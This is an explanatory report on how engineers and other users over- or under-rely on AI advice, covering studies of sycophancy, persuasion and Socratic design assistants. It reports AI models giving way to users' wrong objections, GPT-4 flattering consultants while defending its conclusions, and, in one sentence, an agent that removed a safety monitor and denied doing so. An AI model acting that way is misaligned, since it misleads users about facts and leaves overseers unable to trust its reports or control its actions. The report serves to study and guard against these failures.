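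Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who didn't mind risk, would have bid 45, 35 or 25 cents, depending on that rate. Participants bid less in every case, and the gap was widest for the most accurate tool. They may have under-relied on the tool, but they also had to write their own instructions for it and may have doubted that they could do it well.

This task is closer to design than a quiz is, but it had a right answer because each diagram had to match a given sketch. People also bid before they saw what the tool would produce, so the bids are better evidence of whether people will use a tool at all than of which of its suggestions they will accept.

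### When the AI agrees

Agreement between AIs strongly influences people, though the detailed evidence comes from the trivia tournaments. When a trivia team's two AIs gave the same correct answer, the team switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When the AIs disagreed and one was right, teams switched 45% of the time. Chong's list of publications includes a 2023 study, with Kotovsky and Cagan, of designers working with more than one AI.

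Agreement between answers could lead to both under-reliance and over-reliance on AI. When a team was wrong and one AI had made the same mistake, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time, compared with 3.9% overall. When both AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams gave up their own correct answer in more than 10% of cases, compared with 1.7% overall.

Agreement between independent sources often deserves weight, because they are less likely to make the same mistake. But AI tools may not be independent. The tournament's 16 systems drew on a small set of underlying models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an engineer who checks one assistant's bracket with another may be consulting much the same model.

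The confidence an AI displays may also affect whether people accept its suggestions, but the evidence comes only from quizzes and judgment tasks. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, though less so when they were told immediately whether they were right. The effect on a designer is unclear. In the truss study, self-confidence made people less likely to accept a suggestion, so an AI that sounds certain could make designers more confident in their own ideas and less likely to accept its suggestions. Stated confidence was also a poor guide in the trivia tournaments, where teams that relied on it to revise an answer were right only 52.3% of the time.

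Another factor is how it feels to change one's mind. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, some participants made their own judgment before seeing advice that contradicted it. They felt more confident when they correctly rejected the advice than when they made an error. But when they correctly accepted it, they felt no more confident than when they made an error. If designers react the same way, those who sketch their own bracket first may find it uncomfortable to give it up for a better one.

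### Losing the option of "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) reported that access to AI advice cut people's willingness to say "I don't know" from 44% to 3%. Their paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, covers five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Constantin cited the figures in July 2026 in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*.

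The researchers wanted the AI's advice to be wrong, so they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Language models learn mostly from text, where such details rarely appear, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got these questions wrong. More advanced models often got most of them right, so the results don't show how accurate AI assistants usually are.

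Participants could always decline to answer. In most experiments they could choose whether to see the AI's advice, but in the last one it appeared automatically. In some conditions they gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table shows the share of questions they declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
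|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 (advice shown automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The rate fell in all eight cases, and the drop from 44% to 3% was the largest. In the second experiment, people declined less often even without AI, possibly because being asked to rate their confidence after each answer encouraged them to guess.

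Across the three experiments that measured accuracy with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Some people must have over-relied on the AI, giving up answers that they knew or could have worked out. Participants' confidence, which the researchers measured only in the second experiment, rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. The drop in "I don't know" answers isn't necessarily a failure of judgment, because people lose nothing by typing in the AI's answer instead of leaving a blank when no money is at stake.

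Financial incentives helped a little. People asked for advice less often (4.53 times out of six in the third experiment, down from 5.27) and were right more often when AI was available, but they still did badly. At the average rates in the second experiment, someone with AI would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about eight cents for someone without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues expect the effect to appear wherever an AI readily gives a confident answer, but they tested only film questions. They also didn't test an AI that is usually right, and answering more often could be an improvement for such an AI. The truss experiment, like the bracket ones, gave people no way to decline. Designers at work can usually say that none of the options is good enough, or that they need better load data before they choose. To test whether AI makes designers less likely to say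 these things, an experiment would have to let participants say them.

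## Do people question AI work less when it looks finished?

In most experiments, researchers chose the task and the suggestions. Records of ordinary chats show how people treat an AI's work when they choose the task themselves. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026), which makes the AI assistant Claude, analysed 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. A language model labelled each conversation for 11 behaviours that Anthropic considers signs of skilled AI use, such as stating a goal or checking a fact.

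In 12.3% of the conversations, Claude produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, which could be code, a document, an interactive tool or some other output. The table shows how often users did seven of the 11 things in conversations with and without one. (Rounding explains why some differences are off by 0.1.)

| What the user did | With an artifact (1,209) | Without (8,621) | Difference in percentage points |
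|---|---|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | 64% | 49.3% | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | 42.8% | 28.3% | +14.5 |
| Gave examples of good output | 52.9% | 39.5% | +13.4 |
| Refined the work | 94.1% | 84.5% | +9.7 |
| Pointed out missing context | 15.8% | 21% | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | 5.5% | 9.2% | −3.7 |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | 13% | 16.2% | −3.1 |

When people had Claude make something, they gave it more direction and questioned the result less. The drops were small in percentage points, but fact-checking, which was rare in both cases, was 40% less common with an artifact than without one.

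Anthropic's comparison is only loosely about appearance. It counts both a rough script and a polished report as artifacts, and it didn't measure how finished they looked. The labels are also crude, since one sceptical question in a long conversation counts the same as ten.

### Revising is not the same as questioning

Users questioned Claude's reasoning 5.6 times as often in conversations where they refined the work (17.9%) as in those where they didn't (3.2%). Refining means building on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first response and moving on. Anthropic sensibly advises people to treat the first response as a starting point, but the figure doesn't show that revising makes anyone more critical. An engineer who asks why the AI made a wall so thin is already doing more than accepting the first response, so the two behaviors overlap almost by definition. Difficult tasks may also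 call for both.

The link between refining and questioning makes the artifact result more puzzling. Users refined their work in 94.1% of artifact conversations, so at the average rates above, they would be expected to question the reasoning in about 17% of them, but they did so in 13%.

People may correct finished work by giving instructions rather than asking questions. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, a survey by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), a teacher described generating a picture for a lesson on hand washing. She noticed that it had no soap dispensers, added them to her prompt and tried again. She challenged the output without asking the AI to justify it, so people who question artifacts less may not be challenging them less.

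### Why people might question finished work less

Anthropic suggests that users may treat work as finished if it looks finished. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a study of people with little experience of making charts, provides some support for this. In interviews, eight participants linked their trust in ChatGPT to how clear its charts looked, although they hadn't noticed the charts' design flaws. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", but that person's charts averaged 2.4 flaws each. The participants had no rougher-looking charts for comparison, so they might have missed the same flaws in those.

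A polished look could also make some people less likely to check, because errors in a tidy document may not look suspicious. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed US adults in May 2025 and received 890 relevant answers to an open question about checking. In 11% of those answers, people said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know. Appearance can also lead people to reject good designs, as when students turned down the better drone because it looked odd.

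People don't seem to question an AI answer less when it sounds authoritative. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to label how users replied to 489,283 AI answers in real chats. Users checked or challenged slightly more often after answers that invoked research, experts or another authority. They may have wanted to see the source, since 31.9% of the answers that made a checkable claim used such language and only 1.33% gave a web address.

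Anthropic's second suggestion is that accuracy may matter less in tasks that produce artifacts, such as laying out an interface. Biswas and Lin found that how much users check does vary by task. The tenth of longer conversations in which users checked and challenged the most made up 14.0% of the conversations about technical help but only 5.2% of those about writing. Anthropic's artifacts include both code and documents, and it didn't report results for each separately, so the mix of tasks could have widened the gap or hidden part of it.

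Users may also check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) shows some of this because it links almost 18,000 sessions with AI coding agents to the code developers then saved to their projects. The developers left out about 30% of the code the agents wrote.

The developers also objected in the chat itself, where they corrected the agent, rejected its work, reported a failure or interrupted it in about half of all turns. That is far more resistance than Anthropic found, but Baumann and colleagues counted messages such as "it still crashes", which don't question the agent's reasoning. Their sample also consists of open-source developers who agreed to share their logs and who may be unusually careful.

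When an agent wrote nearly all the saved code, developers kept 65.0% of what it produced, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. It's hard to tell why they kept more. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's code may have suited the task better, or the developers may have looked less closely. An automatic scan found about 3.8 times as many new security weaknesses per line in the agent-written sessions as in code that people wrote themselves. This suggests that developers were missing problems, though the projects may also have differed.

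Another possible explanation, which Anthropic doesn't mention, is that someone who has already explained the goal, the format and what a good result looks like has less missing context to point out later. The table lists the data that would help separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Finished work seems not to need checking | The same content with the same planted errors, shown at random as rough notes or a polished document | People find fewer errors in the polished version |
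| Accuracy matters less in these tasks | Conversations with and without artifacts, matched on task and on the cost of a mistake | The gap shrinks or disappears |
| People check outside the chat | Records of tests, edits and reviews before anyone uses the work | The gap shrinks or disappears once these count as checks |
| Better instructions leave less to question | Users assigned at random to write a short or a detailed brief | People with detailed briefs question less and miss no more errors |

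More than one of these could be true. A designer might be less suspicious of a neat drawing and still send it to a colleague for review.

### Programming with a person or with Copilot

How much people question a suggestion may also depend on whether it came from a person or an AI. In *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025) at Saarland University in Germany gave 19 students 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager. Twelve worked in pairs without AI. The other seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the programmer types, and said their thoughts aloud.

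The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each beginning when somebody needed or offered a piece of knowledge. Human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, and Copilot users averaged 18. The researchers labelled an episode "trust" if the programmer accepted a contribution without fully understanding it, with a remark such as "Fine with me". This is close to what deference means in this report. Episodes with Copilot were more than twice as likely to end in trust as episodes with a human partner.

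Some of those suggestions were worth taking. Most Copilot users forgot the command that makes a change to the database permanent, and in many cases Copilot suggested it. After seeing it in one function, they realized that other functions needed it too. Copilot users also almost never got sidetracked, while pairs abandoned about one episode in eight because something unrelated came up. The study looked at how knowledge passes between partners and didn't assess whether the accepted code worked, so its finding of more deference with Copilot isn't evidence of more over-reliance.

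The comparison also favors the human partner in some ways. A partner can explain a suggestion immediately, but this version of Copilot mostly offered code, and the students had no easy way to ask it small questions. Someone working alone also has less reason to say aloud that they understand something, so the researchers may have missed moments of understanding. One person labelled the episodes, and four others checked a sample. Partners usually suggest ideas by talking, while Copilot offers ready-written code, so the students may have deferred to the machine, to the finished form of its suggestions, or to both.

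### Confidence in the AI

Lee and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week for examples of tasks they had done with it. The participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples (59%).

Participants reported critical thinking less often when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale halved the odds (a coefficient of −0.69, p < 0.001), so a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would fall to about 43%. Each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds. This fits the truss experiment, in which students with more confidence in themselves were less likely to accept the AI's suggestions.

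In this survey, people were less likely to report thinking critically when they were more confident in the AI for the task at hand. Their general trust in AI had no detectable link with whether they reported it (p = 0.967), although the survey is often summarized as showing that trust in AI reduces critical thinking. The survey can't show whether confidence made people think less, and it didn't test whether the AI's work was any good. Confidence can be reasonable, since someone who has watched an AI correct spelling for a year doesn't need to examine every comma.

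Lee and colleagues found no significant difference in reported critical thinking between creating something, finding information and getting advice. This may not count against the idea that people think less about finished products, because the participants counted setting goals and refining prompts as critical thinking. Anthropic's users did more of this kind of work when making artifacts, so extra thought about the request could have offset less thought about the result. The answers also depend on people remembering and correctly describing how they had thought.

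Some of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically had little to do with trust. In the survey, 55 people said the task seemed trivial, 44 said they lacked time, and 58 said they found it hard to inspect the AI's answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. A designer who finds the answers hard to inspect might want to challenge a suggestion but not know where to start.

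### How people do challenge AI work

Most of the checks that Lee and colleagues' participants described were ordinary ones, such as running the code, comparing the output with the client's requirements, or looking things up elsewhere. One nurse checked a ChatGPT leaflet for diabetic patients against her hospital's guidelines. These checks bring in evidence from outside the conversation, whereas asking an assistant whether it is sure only gets another answer from the same assistant.

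In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 coding-agent sessions and found that when a problem was visibly resolved, the user had to correct the agent explicitly 91.49% of the time. They identified problems by looking for developers' objections, so their data leave out mistakes that nobody noticed.

In *To Use or to Refuse?*, Willems, Khan and colleagues (2025) studied a 13-week course in Singapore in which about 500 first-year engineering and architecture students worked in teams to solve a problem on campus and build a working prototype. One team gave the same prompts to Gemini, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude and reviewed the replies together. They used disagreements to look for invented facts and for things they had overlooked.

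Checking one model's answer against another's is cheap and easy to copy, but it works only if the models make different mistakes. Another team asked ChatGPT and DeepSeek for a list of parts for an interactive projector and bought everything they suggested. Several parts were incompatible or too hard to use, and the team spent much more than planned. After that, they checked AI suggestions with experts and tested them before deciding.

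Some teams kept AI out of parts of the work. One designed its product's look by hand because its members found AI designs generic, and another left AI out of follow-up interviews with users. These choices may have been wise, but nobody compared the results with what AI would have produced, so some could have been under-reliance. The evidence comes mainly from 13 teams' logs and eight entries to a design competition, all from volunteers. The competition also asked teams to describe where they had left AI out or found its limits, which gave them a reason to look for such cases.

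## What does an assistant do when a user challenges it?

An engineer who doubts an AI assistant's suggestion will often just tell the assistant, because running a simulation or finding an available colleague takes time. Whether this helps depends on how the assistant responds.

### One objection, three replies

Suppose an engineer asks an assistant how thick a steel hanger rod must be to help hold up a machine that weighs 20 kilonewtons (about two tonnes). The assistant recommends a cross-section of 100 square millimetres and gives a safety factor of 2.5. The safety factor here is the stress at which the steel starts to deform permanently, 250 megapascals, divided by the stress the rod will carry. The assistant has assumed that two rods share the weight equally:

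10,000 newtons ÷ 100 mm² = 100 megapascals, and 250 ÷ 100 = 2.5

The engineer's company requires a safety factor of at least 2. The engineer objects that a single rod will carry the whole machine, which would double the stress and cut the safety factor to 1.25. The drawing shows how many rods carry the machine, which settles whether the objection is correct.

The assistant can re-examine the point by counting the rods in the drawing, which gives the engineer something to check whatever the result. If there are two, it keeps its answer and points to the second rod. It might add that the factor would still drop to 1.25 if one rod were slightly too long and hung slack. If there is only one, it corrects the factor and recommends at least 160 square millimetres.

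The assistant can also back down when it was right. The drawing shows two rods, but the assistant apologises, agrees that the factor is 1.25 and recommends a thicker rod. This is sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. The engineer then rejects a good suggestion, which is under-reliance, and may make the same mistake about shared loads on the next job. Changing an answer isn't always sycophantic, since the same apology would be appropriate if the drawing showed one rod.

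The assistant can instead defend an error with more argument. The drawing shows one rod, but the assistant stands by its figure of 2.5 and adds a table of steel grades, a paragraph on typical safety factors and an assurance that it has double-checked. None of this addresses the number of rods. An engineer who accepts the answer has over-relied on the assistant, and the rod has half the margin it seems to have.

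Both failures mislead because the engineer treats the assistant's reply as evidence of whether the objection is right. The table shows three invented assistants that each receive 100 objections, 50 right and 50 wrong.

| Assistant (invented) | Right objections it concedes | Wrong objections it concedes | Chance the objection was right, if it concedes | Chance the objection was wrong, if it defends |
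|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-examines | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90% | 90% |
| Tends to give way | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 53% | 67% |
| Tends to defend | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 67% | 53% |

An agreeable assistant concedes to almost everyone, so its concession should make an engineer only slightly more confident in an objection. But the concession sounds like confirmation, which makes a wrong objection seem sound. When a stubborn assistant defends its answer, the defense is also weak evidence that the answer is right, but the extra figures it gives make a correct objection seem mistaken.

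### Giving way

In *Persuade AIs*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher described getting GPT-3.5 to drop correct answers to easy questions just by repeating misinformation. Persuasion techniques misled models further. The talk also describes a change in how an OpenAI model replied to someone who insisted that the earth is flat. At first it refused to agree, and later it replied that everyone is entitled to their own belief. The later reply avoids giving way, but an engineer asking about a rod would learn nothing from being told that opinions on safety factors differ.

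GPT-3.5 is several generations old. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) includes conversations in which GPT-4o-mini, a small and also fairly old OpenAI model, gives up correct answers under argument. The researchers then repeated the original question without the arguments to see whether the answer had really changed. This check would be useful in design because an assistant could agree that one rod carries the machine and still use 10 kilonewtons in its next calculation. The conversations are selected examples, so they show that argument can move the model off a correct answer, but not how often.

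More recently, Anthropic found sycophantic behavior in 38% of Claude's guidance conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, and called these two subjects exceptions. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the passage in May 2026. The rate in engineering could be much lower, because the assistant may have a drawing to consult, while someone describing a quarrel with a partner gives it only one side of the story. The rate could also be higher if models treat a professional's objection as a sign that the professional knows better. None of these results measures how often a current model would drop a correct safety factor.

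Training can encourage models to give way. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too sycophantic. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, calling this risky. If people tend to reward agreement with a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings learns to agree. The engineer with the mistaken objection would probably have rated the apology above the correction.

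### Defending an error

The main evidence of assistants arguing back comes from the Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. In *GenAI as a Power Persuader* (2025), Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

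When consultants questioned the recommendation, GPT-4 tended to respond in three stages:

1. It produced more statistics and information in support of its first conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised effort and transparency, but kept the conclusion.
3. If the questions continued, it combined more kinds of appeal, including claims to credibility, further logical arguments and friendly talk of partnership.

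The researchers grouped the tactics under Aristotle's three categories of credibility, logic and emotion. In one appeal to credibility, the model apologised for the confusion and then blamed the user, writing "it seems you did not provide any financial data". In an appeal to emotion, it told a consultant, "You are correct in your assessment".

So an assistant can flatter a user and stick to its answer in the same reply. It might praise the engineer for asking about the rods, apologise for being unclear and still give 2.5. The engineer needs to check whether the answer changed and whether the reply addressed the number of rods.

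Accounts of the sample differ. Walsh describes 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives 244. Skills4Good AI's *Is AI Persuasion Bombing You?* reports that those 244 made 132 attempts to check the model's work. Probably 244 people took part and 72 of them challenged the model. If so, those 72 averaged fewer than two attempts each, and not many can have gone through all three stages unless one attempt covered several messages.

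Skills4Good AI also reports that all 132 attempts led to escalation instead of correction. The way the researchers coded the replies may partly explain why there were no exceptions. They counted visible calculations and structured reasoning as appeals to credibility, and comparisons of data as appeals to logic. A reply that worked through the stress calculation and pointed to the second rod would have the same features. We can't distinguish persuasion from a good answer without knowing whether the model was right and whether its argument addressed the objection.

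It is hard to establish whether a business recommendation is correct. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, doubts that the consultants' task had a correct answer, and says he might also defend his approach against a professor's expert judgment. He adds that a model told to validate its answer will respond as people do when asked the same thing. Many of the consultants' challenges were requests for clarification or justification, and a request for justification invites more argument. An engineer who asks "Why 2.5?" will get reasons for 2.5. "How many rods does the drawing show?" is a better question because the answer could show that the assistant is wrong.

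Classifying the model's tactics doesn't show that they worked. Randazzo told Walsh that people end up persuaded or "simply beaten down enough" to accept the output, but to find out how often that happens, researchers would have to compare consultants' final choices with what they would have chosen without the extra argument. There is some reason to expect an effect. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* describes the model flooding consultants with data and analyses they hadn't requested. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports on a separate study of nearly 77,000 British participants, in which large amounts of information, not all of it true, persuaded people more than personalisation or psychological tricks did. That study looked at persuasion in general rather than at experts checking an analysis.

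GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the study can't show whether current models argue back in the same way. The problem could easily occur in design too. There is nearly always another argument for a recommended bracket shape, just as there is for a recommended clothing brand, and a model can write one in seconds.

The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, asking the assistant for neutral replies, and using separate AI systems to criticise its output. For the rod, the user would only need to open the drawing.

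### What developers want their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. Under the February 2025 version, the assistant was already not supposed to agree to everything and could politely push back. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It announced the change in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*.

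Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that, under the new version, a model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not adopt one just because it thinks they want to hear it. It should also be truthful about what it knows and what it is uncertain about. Under these defaults, the assistant should re-examine the rod calculation rather than apologise or bluff. They leave a gap, because the developer of a steel supplier's chatbot could ask it to argue for the supplier's products.

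To avoid fostering dependence, models should strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a warning against both optimising for immediate approval and deciding privately what someone "really" wants. The model should point out overlooked consequences and help the person reflect, without treating its prediction of what they will eventually choose as their decision. Mowshowitz sums this up as warning people and then letting them go ahead.

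An engineer has the right to decide some matters but not others. An engineer may decide that a factor of 1.25 is acceptable for a temporary stand, and an assistant that warns about the risk and then helps has respected that judgment. But the number of rods is a matter of fact, and an assistant that changes its count because the engineer insists only becomes less accurate. Real exchanges often mix the two, since "2.5 is wrong" may mean that the calculation is mistaken or that the engineer wants a different margin. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, and this ambiguity could be one such case.

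Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should avoid sycophancy and be diplomatic without being dishonest. It may try to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and not by exploiting psychological weaknesses. That would rule out much of what the consultants reportedly encountered. Claude should not encourage reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve needs a different kind of help. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec.

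### Do models follow these rules?

Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. A week before the October revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An engineer who asks an agent whether it ran the simulation needs a true answer.

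A written rule also has little effect if nobody tests whether the model follows it. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update it later withdrew, but the company admitted that it had no pre-deployment evaluation specifically for sycophancy.

OpenAI has since built a broader test, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) describe in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. It has 596 short conversations that cover 225 points in the Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to answer only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

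GPT-4o passed 72% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 89%, the highest rate. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed 84% and 87%. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, although people reviewed the prompts and checked the scoring guides against their own judgments. Guo and Wolfe attribute part of the improvement to changes in the Spec after the older models were trained. They caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously because the scores aren't weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises.

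The test provides little evidence about how a model behaves when an engineer keeps objecting. It averages fewer than three conversations per point, so it can't measure any single rule precisely. The conversations are also short, simple and free of trick questions, whereas the consultants faced the strongest persuasion after repeated challenges. All the scores predate the October 2026 revision.

To test this better in design work, researchers could give an assistant a set of calculations, plant an error in half of them, and raise the same objection to each. They would then record how often the assistant conceded to correct objections and how often to incorrect ones. They would need both rates because an assistant that never admitted a mistake would get the best score on a test that penalised only conceding.

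## Does an assistant that asks questions lead to better designs than one that gives answers?

Engineers have to think about a suggestion before they can object to it. Several research groups have built assistants that try to prompt this thinking by asking questions. Direct advice gives an answer, a correction or a recommended option, such as "Your load is on the wrong end of the bracket." Socratic advice uses questions that leave the person to work out the answer, such as "Which end of the bracket holds up the engine?" Working out an answer themselves may make people less likely to accept a bad one from an AI, but they may also get stuck or lose patience while trying.

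*Is That Clear?* (2026) distinguishes clarifying questions, which collect a user's preferences before the assistant answers, from Socratic questions, which prompt the user to reason about an answer. It cites earlier work in which Socratic questions helped people spot flawed claims. A clarifying question such as "Which alloys can your supplier get?" can improve a design even if the engineer learns nothing from it, because the reply gives the assistant information it lacked.

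### A familiar part that most engineers got wrong

The most relevant evidence comes from Gmeiner and colleagues' *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023). Seven designers, most of them mechanical engineers, tried to design a light, strong bracket to connect a ship's engine to a damper, using the generative design tool in Fusion 360, Autodesk's CAD program. They had to enter the load case, mark the spaces to keep empty for bolts, and choose materials and manufacturing methods.

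The designers watched a 25-minute tutorial first, and after half an hour of supervised work they could take as long as they liked. None of them said afterwards that the task was too difficult, but only one of the seven produced a bracket that met both the structural and the shape requirements. That designer was a 19-year-old student of architecture and mathematics with no industry experience, who went through six rounds of designs. Two engineers with more than 30 years in industry met neither requirement.

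Many of the failures came from the load case. Half of the designers made mistakes converting the loads into the units the software expected. The software also applied the full load to every bolt hole, while the designers expected it to divide the load between them. A designer who enters 12,000 newtons for three holes, expecting 4,000 on each, gets a bracket built to carry 36,000. Most of the designers said aloud that they weren't sure how the software distributed the load (one said, "I hope it's being split evenly"), but only a few found and corrected the mistake.

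Designers also accepted results they could see were odd. One said of a "goofy-looking" bracket with too little room for its bolts, "this is what it gave me, so I don't have a problem with that". This was both deference and over-reliance, because nobody could have bolted the bracket down.

### Twenty designers and a hidden human

Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, repeated the task with 20 mechanical designers who had used Fusion 360 but not its generative design tool. Fifteen of them had help from what they believed was an AI agent but was actually a person, who watched their screen, listened to them think aloud and typed messages that a computer voice read out. This method, called a Wizard of Oz study, lets researchers test an assistant before building it.

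There were five designers in each of four groups:

- **Questions.** An agent called SocratAIs asked questions about the design and answered any question from the designer with another question.
- **Planning, sketching and advice.** An agent called HephAIstus offered a planning document and a drawing board for sketching the forces on the bracket. It also made suggestions, pointed out mistakes and answered factual questions.
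- **Expert.** A generative design specialist from Autodesk helped in whatever way seemed best, short of telling the designer what to do.
- **No support.** These designers worked alone, with the usual help files and tutorials.

The software generated around 20 brackets per designer. Each designer picked three, and the researchers counted only the best one, giving it a point for each criterion it met, out of five. The table shows how many of the five designers in each group met each criterion.

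| | Questions | Planning, sketching and advice | Expert | No support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed a structural simulation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Entered a workable load case | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Neither far too light nor far too heavy | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Left room for the bolts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Fitted the available space | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Mean score out of 5** | **4.0** | **3.2** | **3.4** | **1.0** |
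| New considerations per session | 6.0 | 3.2 | 5.0 | – |
| Average minutes worked | 56 | 82 | 43 | 59 |

The researchers used the videos to identify "new considerations", moments when a designer visibly began to think about a relevant aspect of the design after a message from the agent. Questions prompted one about a quarter of the time (30 times in 118 messages), while the advice agent's messages did so about 8% of the time (16 in 196). Gmeiner and colleagues incorrectly print the second share as 0.06%.

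Even the 8% figure understates how useful the advice agent was. Many of its messages were replies about how to operate the software, and the researchers judged that 101 of the 196 messages helped the designer with the task in some way. The number of new considerations was also only weakly related to the quality of the finished bracket. Across the 15 supported designers, its correlation with the final score works out at about 0.19. One designer had eight new considerations and scored 2, while another had none and scored 4.

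### Four episodes

In the sessions, the same kind of help could work in one case and fail in another. One designer in the questioning group, labelled S3, had entered the load case backwards, so the software was building a bracket for forces the bracket would never face on the ship. The agent asked, "Which side of the bracket is holding the engine weight?", and offered the two possibilities. S3 pictured the real engine, saw the mistake and corrected it. The question worked because S3 already knew how an engine sits on its mount and only had to compare that with the screen.

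Later, the agent asked S3, "What would happen if the load cases were set up incorrectly?" By then the load case was correct, but S3 took the question as a sign that something was wrong and made the load case worse. The final bracket still passed the structural simulation, but S3 lost the point for the load case.

Gmeiner and colleagues describe this as over-reliance, and the cause seems similar, because S3 trusted the agent's supposed knowledge over sound work. But the agent hadn't suggested anything. S3 inferred a suggestion from being asked a question. People often do this in conversation, since a colleague who asks "Are you sure about that load?" usually has a reason.

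Another designer, S1, had placed a force on a part of the bracket that was also marked as fixed. The support absorbs a force applied there, so none of it passes through the rest of the bracket, and the software has no reason to put material there. The agent asked S1 to explain the intention behind this arrangement. S1 did, and became more convinced that it was right, which suggests that explaining an idea can be practice at defending it as well as a way to find gaps in it.

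Telling people about their mistakes didn't always work either. Two designers in the advice group, H1 and H5, had faulty load cases. The agent directly pointed out the faults and suggested corrections more than once, but both designers followed their own intuition, and their brackets each scored 2. This is under-reliance because the advice was right.

H1 didn't distrust the agent in general. In the interview, H1 praised its explanation that the loads were cancelling each other out. H1 had also corrected a misread weight after another of the agent's messages, and called this "extremely helpful". H1 could fix the weight by rereading the brief, but the load case depended on how H1 understood the forces, and being told that it was wrong may not have been enough to change that understanding.

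### Can the study separate asking from telling?

The questioning group scored 0.8 points higher on average than the advice group, but that is weak evidence that questions are better. Of the 252 ways to divide those ten scores into two groups of five, 120 produce a gap at least that large. If one questioned designer who scored 5 had swapped groups with one advised designer who scored 2, the advice group would have had the higher average.

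The gap in scores is less reliable than it looks because the five points weren't independent. All eight designers who entered a workable load case also passed the structural simulation and got a sensible mass. Of the 12 who didn't enter one, three passed the simulation and one got a sensible mass. So one decision about the loads could be worth three of the five points, and the questioning group had only one more designer who entered a workable load case.

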